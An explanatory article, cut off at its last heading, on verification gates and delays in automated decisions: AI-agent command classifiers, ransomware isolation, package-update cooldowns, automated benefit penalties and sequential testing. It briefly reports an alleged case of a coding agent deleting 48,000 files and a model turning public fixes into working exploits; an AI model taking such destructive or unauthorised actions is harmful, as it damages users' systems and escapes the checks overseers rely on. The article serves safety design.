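# Deliberation delays and verification gates in high-stakes automated decisions

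## What a verification gate does and the two ways it can fail

A verification gate is a check between an automated system's decision to act and the action itself. The gate can pass the action, delay it, or refuse it. Some implanted defibrillators have a gate that, after the device detects a dangerously fast heartbeat, waits to see whether the rhythm settles before allowing a shock. In nuclear warning, the gate has been human judgement. In 1983 Soviet systems indicated a possible missile attack, but RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the warning did not automatically trigger a decision to strike back.

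Gates now also check AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions of the company's coding agent on most individual and team plans would run behind an automatic check. A separate classifier reviews the agent's commands before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

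A gate delays an action to allow time to check whether it is right. If the action was needed, the delay itself does damage. Most of the difficulty in designing a gate comes from this conflict between checking and acting promptly.

### The parts of a gate

A gate takes a proposed action and evidence about whether it should go ahead. In Claude Code, the action might be a shell command, a web request or a change to files outside the project. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the gate is a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because engineers did not want those explanations to lead it to a bad decision.

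The evidence threshold is the probability, or the strength of evidence, at which the gate lets the action through. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a model that reads both images and text answers yes or no to whether a step should run now, before each step that changes something on the computer. The gate blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches a fixed value. Raising that value reduces the number of steps blocked wrongly but increases the number allowed wrongly.

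A gate should require stronger evidence for actions where a mistake would be more serious. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose memory holds a sixty-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. That is good enough for posting routine printed documents. For a valuable item, the agent should confirm the address first, and if it cannot, it should not ship.

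A gate also needs a limit on how long it may hold the action, and a default, which is what the system does if the time runs out without a verdict. Claude Code's gate limits the number of refusals instead of the time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over. If the program is running with no human to ask, it shuts down. Its default is therefore not to act, which is sensible for a coding task but could kill the patient if a defibrillator did the same.

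The last part is the fast path, a rule that shortens or skips the delay when the evidence is overwhelming. Microsoft's Defender security software has one for cutting off compromised devices and accounts during a cyberattack. It acts without waiting for a person, but only where its detectors have been right at least 99% of the time on production data. Claude Code has a different kind of shortcut, which lets file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, however weak the evidence, because little can go wrong.

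Defender's isolation of a device is also a holding action, a limited and reversible step that the system takes while the main decision is pending. It covers only the devices involved in the incident, it expires, and security staff can lift it at any time. Holding actions can also do harm. The RSIS commentary points out that in a military crisis, a deployment meant to keep options open may look to the other side like preparation for escalation, and so change the situation that leaders are trying to interpret.

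Many checks have some of these parts but are not gates. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets three conditions that separate a real check from advice: the verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the work, the system must obey it, and the number of retries must be finite, with a stated refusal when they run out. The paper uses "gate" only for checks written as ordinary program logic and calls a check by a model a "judge", but the wider sense of "gate" covers both. In the paper's pilot, agents without such checks answered none of ten questions, and every run continued until it hit a limit on steps or text. One version with checks answered eight of ten and declined the other two. The pilot used one small model and only five distinct questions, so the scores mean little, but the difference between declining to answer and running until a limit is clear.

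A refusal does not have to be final. The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) has three verdicts: allow, ask and block. It returns "ask" when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and "block" when the evidence contradicts the action or the required record of the evidence's source is missing.

### Checks before, during and after an action

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI agents and sorted them partly by when the check happens. Some systems check a complete plan before any of it runs. Others check each action just before it runs, which the survey calls "runtime verification" even though the check precedes the action. Both can work as gates. Checking the whole plan is possible only if the agent produces one in advance, while checking step by step cannot account for steps the agent has not yet generated.

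A check during an action usually means a monitor that can interrupt it. The monitor can limit damage but not undo what has already happened. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second, so more than 4,600 would have been deleted before a monitor with a ten-second delay reacted.

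Checks after the fact are useful for audits and, where possible, repairs, but they depend on somebody noticing an error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often faulty edits give no warning. The study applied 640 edits to real program files in several formats, having specified in advance what each file should look like afterwards. When the instruction used line numbers and the file had shifted by a single line, 99.1% of the edits corrupted the file without producing an error message. Later tests would catch the damage only if they covered that part of the file. Edits that quoted the surrounding code exactly failed openly instead, so the agent could try again.

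Only a check before the action can prevent irreversible harm. But Althoubi's verifier establishes only whether a command can run as written, and has no information about whether the command was a good idea. Later checks are still worth having to catch errors the gate misses.

### Wrongful action and wrongful hold

A gate can fail by allowing an action that should not have gone ahead (a wrongful action) or by delaying or refusing one that should have (a wrongful hold).

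The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in two bodies of work on these errors. An alarm detects a reason to act, so a false positive leads to a wrongful action, such as Defender isolating a healthy laptop or a doctor treating a healthy patient. A check on an AI agent detects a reason *not* to act. Anthropic defines a false positive in this setting as a harmless action that the check blocks, and a false negative as a dangerous action that it lets through. A gate with "a low false-positive rate" could therefore be one that rarely allows wrongful actions or one that rarely blocks harmless ones, depending on the convention.

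| Error | In alarm systems | In research on AI-agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful action | Follows from a false positive | False negative |
| Wrongful hold | Follows from a false negative | False positive |

A gate can easily avoid either error if it ignores the other. Refusing every action prevents all wrongful ones but also holds back every action that was needed, while passing everything avoids wrongful holds but prevents no harm. Wang and colleagues tested a policy of passing everything on simulated tasks in which some of an agent's stored information had gone out of date, and harmful actions went through in two-thirds of cases. Running every available check before deciding only reduced that to about 24%, because some checks were unreliable and some facts had no check at all. Their own gate, which chose its checks according to the action at stake, let no harmful action through and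 held back no safe one, with less checking. This is a very good result, but the test set was built to the same pattern as the data used to tune the gate. When they applied the core of the method to a different set of tasks, it did hold back some safe actions.

Between the extremes, catching more bad actions usually means stopping more good ones. Althoubi tested this on 9,930 shell commands, of which 1,986 were valid. Checking the grammar and whether the named program existed caught half of the invalid commands and refused no valid ones. Adding a check on each command's options caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also refused 10% of the valid ones. When he had the gate withhold judgement on one ambiguous style of option, it refused only 7% of the valid commands and still caught as many invalid ones, partly because none of the invalid commands used that style. Besides adjusting the threshold,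 a designer who knows where the evidence is weak can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and calibration

A gate usually works from a probability rather than proof, and each new piece of evidence raises or lowers that probability. The change is easiest to calculate in odds, which are the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

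Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, work through a case from eye medicine. About 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have the commonest form of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. A certain scan is positive in 60% of people with the disease and in 3% of people without it, so a positive scan has a likelihood ratio of 60/3, or 20. For a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing else:

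- odds before the scan: 2.5 / 97.5 ≈ 0.026
- odds after a positive scan: 0.026 × 20 ≈ 0.51
- probability after the scan: 0.51 / 1.51 ≈ 34%

Parikh and colleagues round the starting odds up to 0.03 and get 38%. Without rounding, the result is about 34%, and counting people gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 people, 25 have glaucoma, and 15 of them test positive. About 29 of the 975 people without glaucoma also test positive.

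Here a likelihood ratio of 20 leaves the disease less likely than not because it was rare to begin with, even though a ratio above 10 is "often conclusive" under the article's rule of thumb. Alarms for rare emergencies have the same problem. Adding raised eye pressure and a damaged optic disc to the scan result raises the probability above 98%. But multiplying the ratios together assumes that the findings err independently, and they may not.

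A gate's decisions are only as good as the probabilities it uses. Those probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, if a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, 10 in every 100 of them should turn out to have the condition. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart-disease risk that an earlier study had tested on 2 million British patients. The models were almost equally good at ranking people from low to high risk, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 206. Badly calibrated probabilities in effect give a gate a different threshold from the one its designers chose.

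Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rare.

### An example: disconnecting a hospital

Suppose a program monitors a hospital's computers and is allowed to disconnect the whole network when it detects signs of possible ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. Disconnecting the network stops an attack from spreading, but it also cuts staff off from systems they use to treat patients.

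*University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) illustrates the stakes. On 26 October 2026, hospital staff received phone alerts telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop computer. Ambulances went to other hospitals for about two hours, and outpatient surgery stopped for the rest of the day. The health system has the state's only top-level trauma centre. The attack itself would have caused some of the disruption, so not all of it can be attributed to disconnecting.

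The numbers for the example are invented:

- One alarm in 100 is a real attack.
- A wrongful disconnection costs 90 units of harm.
- A missed attack costs 210 units.
- Each further check takes five minutes. It comes back positive in 80% of real attacks and in 10% of false alarms.

The alarm in this example is uncorroborated, so it is much less reliable than the detectors on which Microsoft lets Defender act. A wrongful action would be disconnecting a healthy network, and a wrongful hold would be leaving the network connected during an attack. Disconnecting at every alarm would be wrong 99 times in 100. Never disconnecting would be wrong only once, but that one error would let a real attack continue. The program can run more checks before it decides, but a real attack may keep spreading during each five-minute wait.

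## Choosing which actions to hold and working out what waiting costs

Designing a gate starts with sorting actions by how reversible they are, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how fast harm grows during the delay. Claude Code's permission tiers do a version of this for coding agents.

People can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. A software registry can withdraw a malicious release within hours, but it cannot take back the passwords the release has already stolen. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but that does not help a family that has already been evicted. The same command to delete a folder can be trivial or serious, depending on whether last night's backup worked. Actions therefore have to be sorted by their consequences, including how long a reversal takes and what happens in the meantime.

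Actions that do little harm can pass without a hold, even irreversible ones such as sending a routine email. If an action could do real harm but staff can quickly undo it, a monitor and a tested way to reverse it may be enough. Holding makes most sense for actions that are both harmful and hard to undo, unless waiting would do more damage than a mistake.

That last condition depends on the delay cost, which can grow in different ways. The losses in this table are invented:

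| Delay cost | Example | Loss after 1, 7 and 14 days | What follows for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Deleting an old archive that takes up almost no space | 0, 0, 0 | Hold for as long as useful evidence may still arrive |
| Steady | Stopping a payment that may be fraudulent | 2, 14, 28 | Run another check only if it is worth more than the loss while it runs |
| Steep after a deadline | Renewing a licence that a factory needs to operate, due on day 10 | 0, 0, 400 | Finish checking before the deadline, and settle in advance what happens if the checks are late |

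An average would hide the difference between the last two rows. Averaged over 14 days, the loss from delaying the licence is about 29 units a day, but none of it occurs in the first week, and by the end of the second it is disastrous.

Often nobody knows the deadline in advance. In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw, known as React2Shell, that let attackers run commands on other people's servers. According to Netlify's *Ongoing response to React2Shell*, attempts to exploit it on the hosting company's network rose from zero to a significant level within hours of the first public exploit. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) urged customers whose applications were online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December, a day after the disclosure, to replace any secrets those applications used. A gate holding the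 fix for three days would have missed that cut-off. When the deadline is unknown, the gate needs a way to end the hold early if the situation changes.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why waiting can be worthwhile even when acting now looks better. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* study projects such as building on wild land, which cannot be restored afterwards. Someone who waits can still build later, so if information about the land's value may arrive in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. A calculation that treats the decision as now or never omits this benefit and so favours the irreversible choice too often. This is true even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

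Suppose a program proposes to delete an archive. Deletion would save 10 units in storage costs this month and 20 over the following months. There is a 20% chance that somebody will need the archive later, and losing it would then cost 100. An audit due in a month will establish whether the archive will be needed.

- Delete now: 10 + 20 − (0.2 × 100) = 10
- Never delete: 0
- Wait for the audit, and delete only if nobody needs the archive: 0.8 × 20 = 16

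Deleting now is better than never deleting, but waiting is better than either, even though it gives up this month's saving. All of the value of waiting comes from the audit, because without one, deleting a month late would save 20 but lose an average of 20, for a net value of zero.

The quality of the audit also matters. If it misses half of the archives that somebody will need, it will find no need in 90% of cases. Deleting in those cases saves 18 on average but loses 10, because one archive in ten is both deleted and needed. The net value of waiting falls to 8, and the program should delete at once. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it produces evidence worth more than what is lost by waiting. If nobody checks anything during the delay, it has no benefit.

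The argument reverses when inaction is the choice that can't be undone. Suppose the archive sits on a disk with a 20% chance of failing this month, and copying it elsewhere costs 10. An inspection next month would show whether the copy was necessary, but the disk may fail before then. Waiting therefore carries an expected loss of 20 (0.2 × 100), twice the cost of copying. The program should copy the archive now, even though the copy will probably turn out to be unnecessary, because it can delete the copy later.

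In many real cases, allowing a harmful action and delaying a needed one are both irreversible errors. For example, an attacker may steal a computer owner's credentials if the computer installs a malicious update or goes without a security fix.

### Cooldowns on software updates

Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote and published in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Update bots watch the registries and propose new versions as they appear. An attacker who steals a maintainer's login can publish a malicious version of a popular package, which the bots will then offer to thousands of projects. A cooldown is a gate that makes the bot, or the package manager that installs the software, ignore any release younger than a set age. The delay gives other people time to find the malicious release and the registry time to remove it, but the cooldown does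 no checking of its own.

Malicious releases of popular packages have usually been short-lived. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Google reports that npm removed them within three hours.

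The most detailed figures come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used stolen credentials. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was 2.5 days, and the removal time for one release is unknown. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases. A three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, and extending it to seven days would not have kept out any more.

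The sample is small and contains only attacks that somebody discovered and wrote up. Other collections include slower attacks. William Woodruff, whose blog post of November 2025 did much to popularise cooldowns, looked at ten prominent attacks, and Andrew Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that eight of them had windows of opportunity shorter than a week. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed in the registry from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. No practical cooldown would have stopped it. GitHub also acknowledges that cooldowns do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainers or a compromised build system.

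Few projects used cooldowns at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update bot. Between July 2025, when the feature became generally available, and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) adopted a cooldown. The researchers could find a motive for 92 of these adoptions, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from an automatic security checker.

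Dependabot allows separate delays for major, minor and patch releases, but each of these options appeared in fewer than 10% of the configurations. Nearly all set a single general delay, and 157 of those 244 chose seven days. When projects later changed the general delay, they always raised it, from three or four days to seven. No project removed cooldowns altogether. Tanaka and colleagues caution that the popularity of seven days does not make it the best choice. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced on 14 July that Dependabot would wait three days unless a project chose otherwise. Judging by Santos-Grueiro's figures, three days is a sensible compromise.

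#### What late fixes cost

A cooldown also delays good releases, some of which fix security flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the security firm added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. About 23% of them had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published, and another 15% had it within the following month. A week's delay could matter a great deal for these. But the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, so a project could have waited a week and still installed the fix in time for most of the flaws on the list. The median was 120 days in 2025.

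The harm from delaying a security fix therefore barely grows with time for most flaws but grows very quickly for a minority, and it may be impossible to tell on the day of release which group a flaw belongs to. AI is making the fast-growing kind more likely. A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

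Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, criticise cooldowns for keeping projects on old versions longer, and take the opposite approach. Their gate checks each package version a coding agent requests against the registry, blocks anything but the latest release and tells the agent which version to use. Without the gate, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, often because the models relied on memory.

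Both gates address a real danger, but they conflict. If an attacker published a malicious version an hour ago, *YUL* would steer the agent towards it. The conflict is limited, because the outdated versions in the experiment were often far behind. For example, both models kept writing version 4 of one common component when version 7 was available. A rule requiring the newest release that is at least three days old would catch such errors and still leave time to discover most attacks.

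#### Exempting urgent fixes

Tools usually exempt urgent fixes from the delay so that they don't arrive late. Dependabot's cooldown applies only to ordinary updates, and the bot still proposes security updates immediately. But Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* notes that npm's cooldown launched without a way to exempt urgent fixes.

Dependabot recognises a security update by a published advisory, which describes the flaw and the versions it affects. But the fix often comes out before the advisory, and until the advisory appears, the bot treats the fix as an ordinary release. *X.js* (2026), a collection of reproducible flaws in npm packages, reports that for four types of flaw, the yearly median gap between fix and advisory has been one to five days since 2023. With a three-day cooldown, the exemption cuts the wait to one day if the gap is one day, but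 makes no difference if the gap is five days, because the cooldown has already expired. During the gap, anyone who compares the old and new code may be able to work out the flaw.

Attackers can also exploit an exemption. In the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), one reader objected that if maintainers could trigger instant upgrades, a malicious maintainer could bypass the delay. Another suggested requiring a vulnerability report with each urgent release. Anyone can file such a report, but an attacker may not want the attention. The exemption is safer if it depends on something the release's publisher does not control, such as an advisory that somebody else has reviewed.

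Urgent fixes and attacks can look similar. The package manager pnpm has an optional policy that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than for earlier releases, since somebody may have stolen the maintainer's login. In July 2023 a maintainer of the package semver published a security fix for an older version by hand, without the usual record of how it was built. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages under the policy, 16 installations failed, 14 of them because of that fix. Many projects have responded by listing exceptions. Santos-Grueiro advises them to exempt an exact version rather than a whole package. After the policy blocked a genuine release of axios, 0.30.3, a project that exempted all of axios would also have let in 0.30.4, which an attacker had published.

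#### If everyone waits

Cooldowns seem to depend on other people not using them. If every project waited a week, a malicious release might go unnoticed for a week. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects on moral grounds that people who wait are using everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers".

According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replied that much of the search for malware does not depend on victims. Security companies have a financial incentive to find it quickly, and maintainers and registries also look for it. Besides, some people will always want the newest version.

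Scanners can examine a release whether or not anybody has installed it. But the short detection times all come from a period when most projects updated promptly, and they don't separate attacks that scanners found from attacks discovered because they had harmed somebody. If many were discovered through harm, detection will slow down as more projects adopt cooldowns. Registries could check this by recording how each malicious release was discovered and tracking whether detection times lengthen.

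Paterson's alternative is to move the gate to the registry, which would hold every new release for a few days before offering it to the public. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who might notice that none of them had made it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue like this would protect people who never configure anything and guarantee the searchers a head start. Woodruff agreed that it would be preferable but thought instant publication would be hard to take away now that developers expect it. The queue would also still need an exemption for urgent fixes, which could be abused in the same ways.

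### Automated benefit decisions

The person who sets the delay for a software update usually suffers the consequences of both errors. But when a public authority automates decisions about benefits, its mistakes mainly affect other people.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to the claimant when it found a discrepancy. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. Many of the accused had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency sent its notices. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

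The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and concluded that about 93% were wrong. Some people reported fines as high as $100,000 (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024, *The Spectrum of AI Integration*).

MiDAS gave claimants ten days to answer a questionnaire, but this delay produced almost no useful evidence. Honest people who never saw the questionnaire and guilty people who ignored it both failed to reply, so the likelihood ratio of silence was probably close to 1. When the time ran out, the system penalized the claimant by default. Waiting for a staff review would have harmed the state very little. Where the claimant no longer received benefits, a hold would only have postponed the collection of a debt. At the error rate the agency found, each 100 cases reviewed by staff would have meant 7 justified penalties delayed and 93 unjustified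 ones prevented.

American constitutional law has a test for how much checking should come before the government takes something away. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake, including how badly a wrongful decision would hurt the person
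- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and effort that additional safeguards would require

These correspond closely to the quantities in a gate. The private interest is the harm from a wrongful action, the value of additional safeguards is the benefit of another check, and the government's interest covers the resources the check uses and much of the loss from delay.

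The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the decision rested largely on doctors' written reports, and he could recover the missing payments if he won later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare, because people who depended on it might have nothing to live on while they waited. The cases differed partly in how reversible the harm was, since back pay makes up for lost income much better if the person had other means in the meantime.

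By the same test, MiDAS should have had much more checking before it acted. Unlike in Eldridge's case, the penalties were severe, the existing procedure was nearly always wrong, and having a staff member read the file would have been a cheap safeguard.

The test lists what to weigh but not how much weight each factor deserves, so two judges can apply it to the same facts and disagree. That makes it a weak guide to designing an automated gate, which needs actual numbers, or at least a fixed rule. But the Court did settle that procedures should be judged by how they work in typical cases. A gate likewise has to apply its rules to classes of action, even though the rules will fit some individual cases badly.

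Martin and colleagues are mainly concerned with how broad those classes should be. They object to rules that treat every use of AI in benefits as high-risk and require the same safeguards for each. Software that turns scanned forms into text can influence a claim, but much less than a system that refuses claims by itself. If an office spends its staff's time reviewing scanned text, claimants wait longer for money they need. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, 97% of unemployment claims were paid on time, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. Human decisions are not automatically safe either. In 2022, nearly half of food assistance refusals were either wrong or issued without proper notice. A benefits system should therefore hold a finding of fraud until somebody has examined it, but process scanned forms without waiting for a review.

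## Setting the evidence threshold and deciding when to stop checking

The hospital program has to decide how likely an attack must be to justify disconnecting the network, and how many checks to run first. In the simplest case, the program has no checks left and must decide at once.

### Deciding with no checks left

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L_A the loss from a wrongful action and L_H the loss from a wrongful hold. Disconnecting is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_A. Leaving the network connected is a mistake only if the attack is real, so its expected loss is p × L_H. Disconnecting therefore has the smaller expected loss when

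p > L_A / (L_A + L_H)

In the example, the loss is 90 units for a wrongful disconnection and 210 for a missed attack, so the evidence threshold is 90/300, or 30%. It is below 50% because missing an attack is worse than disconnecting needlessly. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so a designer who cannot put a figure on either loss can still set it by judging that one is, say, twice as bad as the other.

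A positive check has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8, and a negative one has a ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22. If the checks err independently, a run of positive results has this effect:

| Positive checks in a row | Odds of an attack | Probability | Best choice with no checks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1% | Leave connected |
| 1 | 0.081 | 7.5% | Leave connected |
| 2 | 0.65 | 39% | Disconnect |
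| 3 | 5.2 | 84% | Disconnect |

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the same formula to medicine in 1975, for doctors who must decide, without further tests, whether to treat. The thresholds it gives can be far from those doctors say they would use. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when to start treating suspected tuberculosis. The calculated threshold for tuberculosis of the lungs was around a 2–3% probability of disease, because untreated tuberculosis is often fatal and the treatment is much less dangerous. Most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%.

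Part of the gap comes from losses that the calculation leaves out. In one of the studies, 28 health workers in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5% when asked directly. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the medical harms was 2.8%, and it rose to 11.9% when the calculation included cost and the regret of harming a patient with needless treatment. A designer who picks a gate's threshold by intuition could be just as far off. It is better to calculate the threshold and, if it looks wrong, work out which loss is missing.

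### The value of one more check

After two positive checks, the probability of an attack is 39%, which is above the threshold. But if a third check is available, the program has another option:

- Disconnect now: 0.607 × 90 ≈ 54.7
- Leave the network connected and stop checking: 0.393 × 210 ≈ 82.5
- Run a third check and disconnect only if it is positive: (0.393 × 0.2 × 210) + (0.607 × 0.1 × 90) ≈ 22.0

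The third check lowers the expected loss by about 32.7 units, before counting the delay. Waiting five minutes does damage only if the attack is real, which has a probability of 0.393, so the check is worth running unless waiting during a real attack would do more than 32.7/0.393, or about 83 units, of damage. That is 40% of the loss from missing the attack altogether. The program should therefore wait unless the ransomware spreads extremely fast, even though it should disconnect if it had to choose now.

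After three positive checks, a fourth is useless by itself because a negative result would lower the probability of an attack from 84% to 53%, and the program would still disconnect. Two negative results would lower it to 20%, which is enough to change the decision. Planning for up to two more checks therefore has some value, but only if each five-minute delay adds less than about 5 units of loss in a real attack.

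A single further check can change the decision only within a certain range of probabilities. Let s be the chance of a positive result in a real attack and f the chance in a false alarm. In this notation, the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for a medical test become:

- Lower limit: f × L_A / (f × L_A + s × L_H) = 9/177 ≈ 5%
- Upper limit: (1 − f) × L_A / ((1 − f) × L_A + (1 − s) × L_H) = 81/123 ≈ 66%

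The check is useful only between 5% and 66%, because whatever it found, the program would leave the network connected below that range and disconnect it above. The useful range is narrower if running the check has any downside.

The range in which testing is useful changes with the losses. One study in the review presented doctors in South Africa with imaginary patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable inpatients, the doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of about an 80% probability of tuberculosis, which made a rapid laboratory test useful between 8% and 97%. For unstable inpatients, the threshold was 3.4%, and the test was useful only between 0.08% and 23%. Above 23%, it was better to treat them without testing. A gate's range also needs to change if the harm from a wrongful hold depends on the state of the system it protects.

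Valuing checks one at a time can make a program skip checks that would be worthwhile as a series. In the hospital example, the initial alarm has a 1% chance of being real. This is below the lower limit of 5%, so no single check could justify disconnecting, and a program that looked only one check ahead would never run any. But if it plans for up to three checks, stopping at the first negative result and disconnecting after three positive ones, the expected loss per alarm falls from 2.1 units to about 1.1, before counting losses from delay. The plan is also quick, because nearly nine in ten alarms end after the first check.

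### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general rule for when to stop collecting evidence during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, it answered a problem that had been put to the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published it as the sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two hypotheses, here a real attack and a false alarm. The designer first chooses two error rates: α, the chance of disconnecting in a false alarm, and β, the chance of leaving the network connected in a real attack. The program then follows these steps:

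1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. Run a check and multiply the ratio by its likelihood ratio (8 if positive, 0.22 if negative).
3. If the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, disconnect.
4. If the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), leave the network connected and stop checking.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With α at 1% and β at 5%, the boundaries are 95 and about 0.051. Two positive checks give a ratio of 64, which is not enough to stop, but three give 512. Two negative checks at the start give 0.049, which just crosses the lower boundary. If the results are mixed, the program continues checking. The formulas for the boundaries are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. In this example, the overshoot lowers the actual error rates from the chosen 1% and 5% to about 0.4% and 4.4%.

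The test needs about 2.7 checks on average when the alarm is false and 3.9 when the attack is real. A program that always ran a fixed number of checks would need seven to keep both errors within the same limits. At five minutes per check, the test takes an average of about 14 minutes for a false alarm and 19 for an attack, compared with 35 for the fixed number. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* reports a similar saving, a factor of two to three, for measurements with normally distributed noise.

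The program disconnects in only 0.4% of false alarms, but about 30% of its disconnections would still be unnecessary because real attacks are so rare. Wald's test accounts for how common attacks are and how much harm each error does only if the designer uses those facts to choose α and β. A Bayesian version, which is more useful for a gate, calculates the boundaries from the probability of an attack, the loss from each type of error and the loss from each check. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* explains that the best rule is still a sequential probability ratio test.

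Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whether the attack is real or the alarm is false. The first case matters for the hospital, where delay does damage only during a real attack.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that the theorem applies when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. The designer must also know that distribution under each hypothesis. For dependent observations, Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that the test is still close to the best when the permitted error rates are very small, provided evidence accumulates at a steady average rate. The theorem concerns the average length of a test, so a particular test can last much longer than expected. A time limit on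 the gate prevents this but changes which rule is best.

Agents that search for information must also decide when to stop, and they often continue for too long. *STARE* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer multiple-choice questions about long videos by searching them in rounds. It treated the possible answers as competing hypotheses and each search result as an observation. On average, the agents spent 45% of their tokens (the units of text and images a model processes) after they had found frames from which the same model could answer correctly.

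The researchers' system learns from recorded runs when to stop, treating one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10% of the tokens in an average run. It used 58.5% fewer tokens than the original agents and raised accuracy from 49.2% to 58.3%. But the higher accuracy came from making the model look again at the frames it had found, instead of answering from its notes. Doing this at the end of full-length runs gave 59.7%, so stopping early lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. By the researchers' weighting, the tokens saved outweigh that loss.

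### Why the threshold should fall as a deadline approaches

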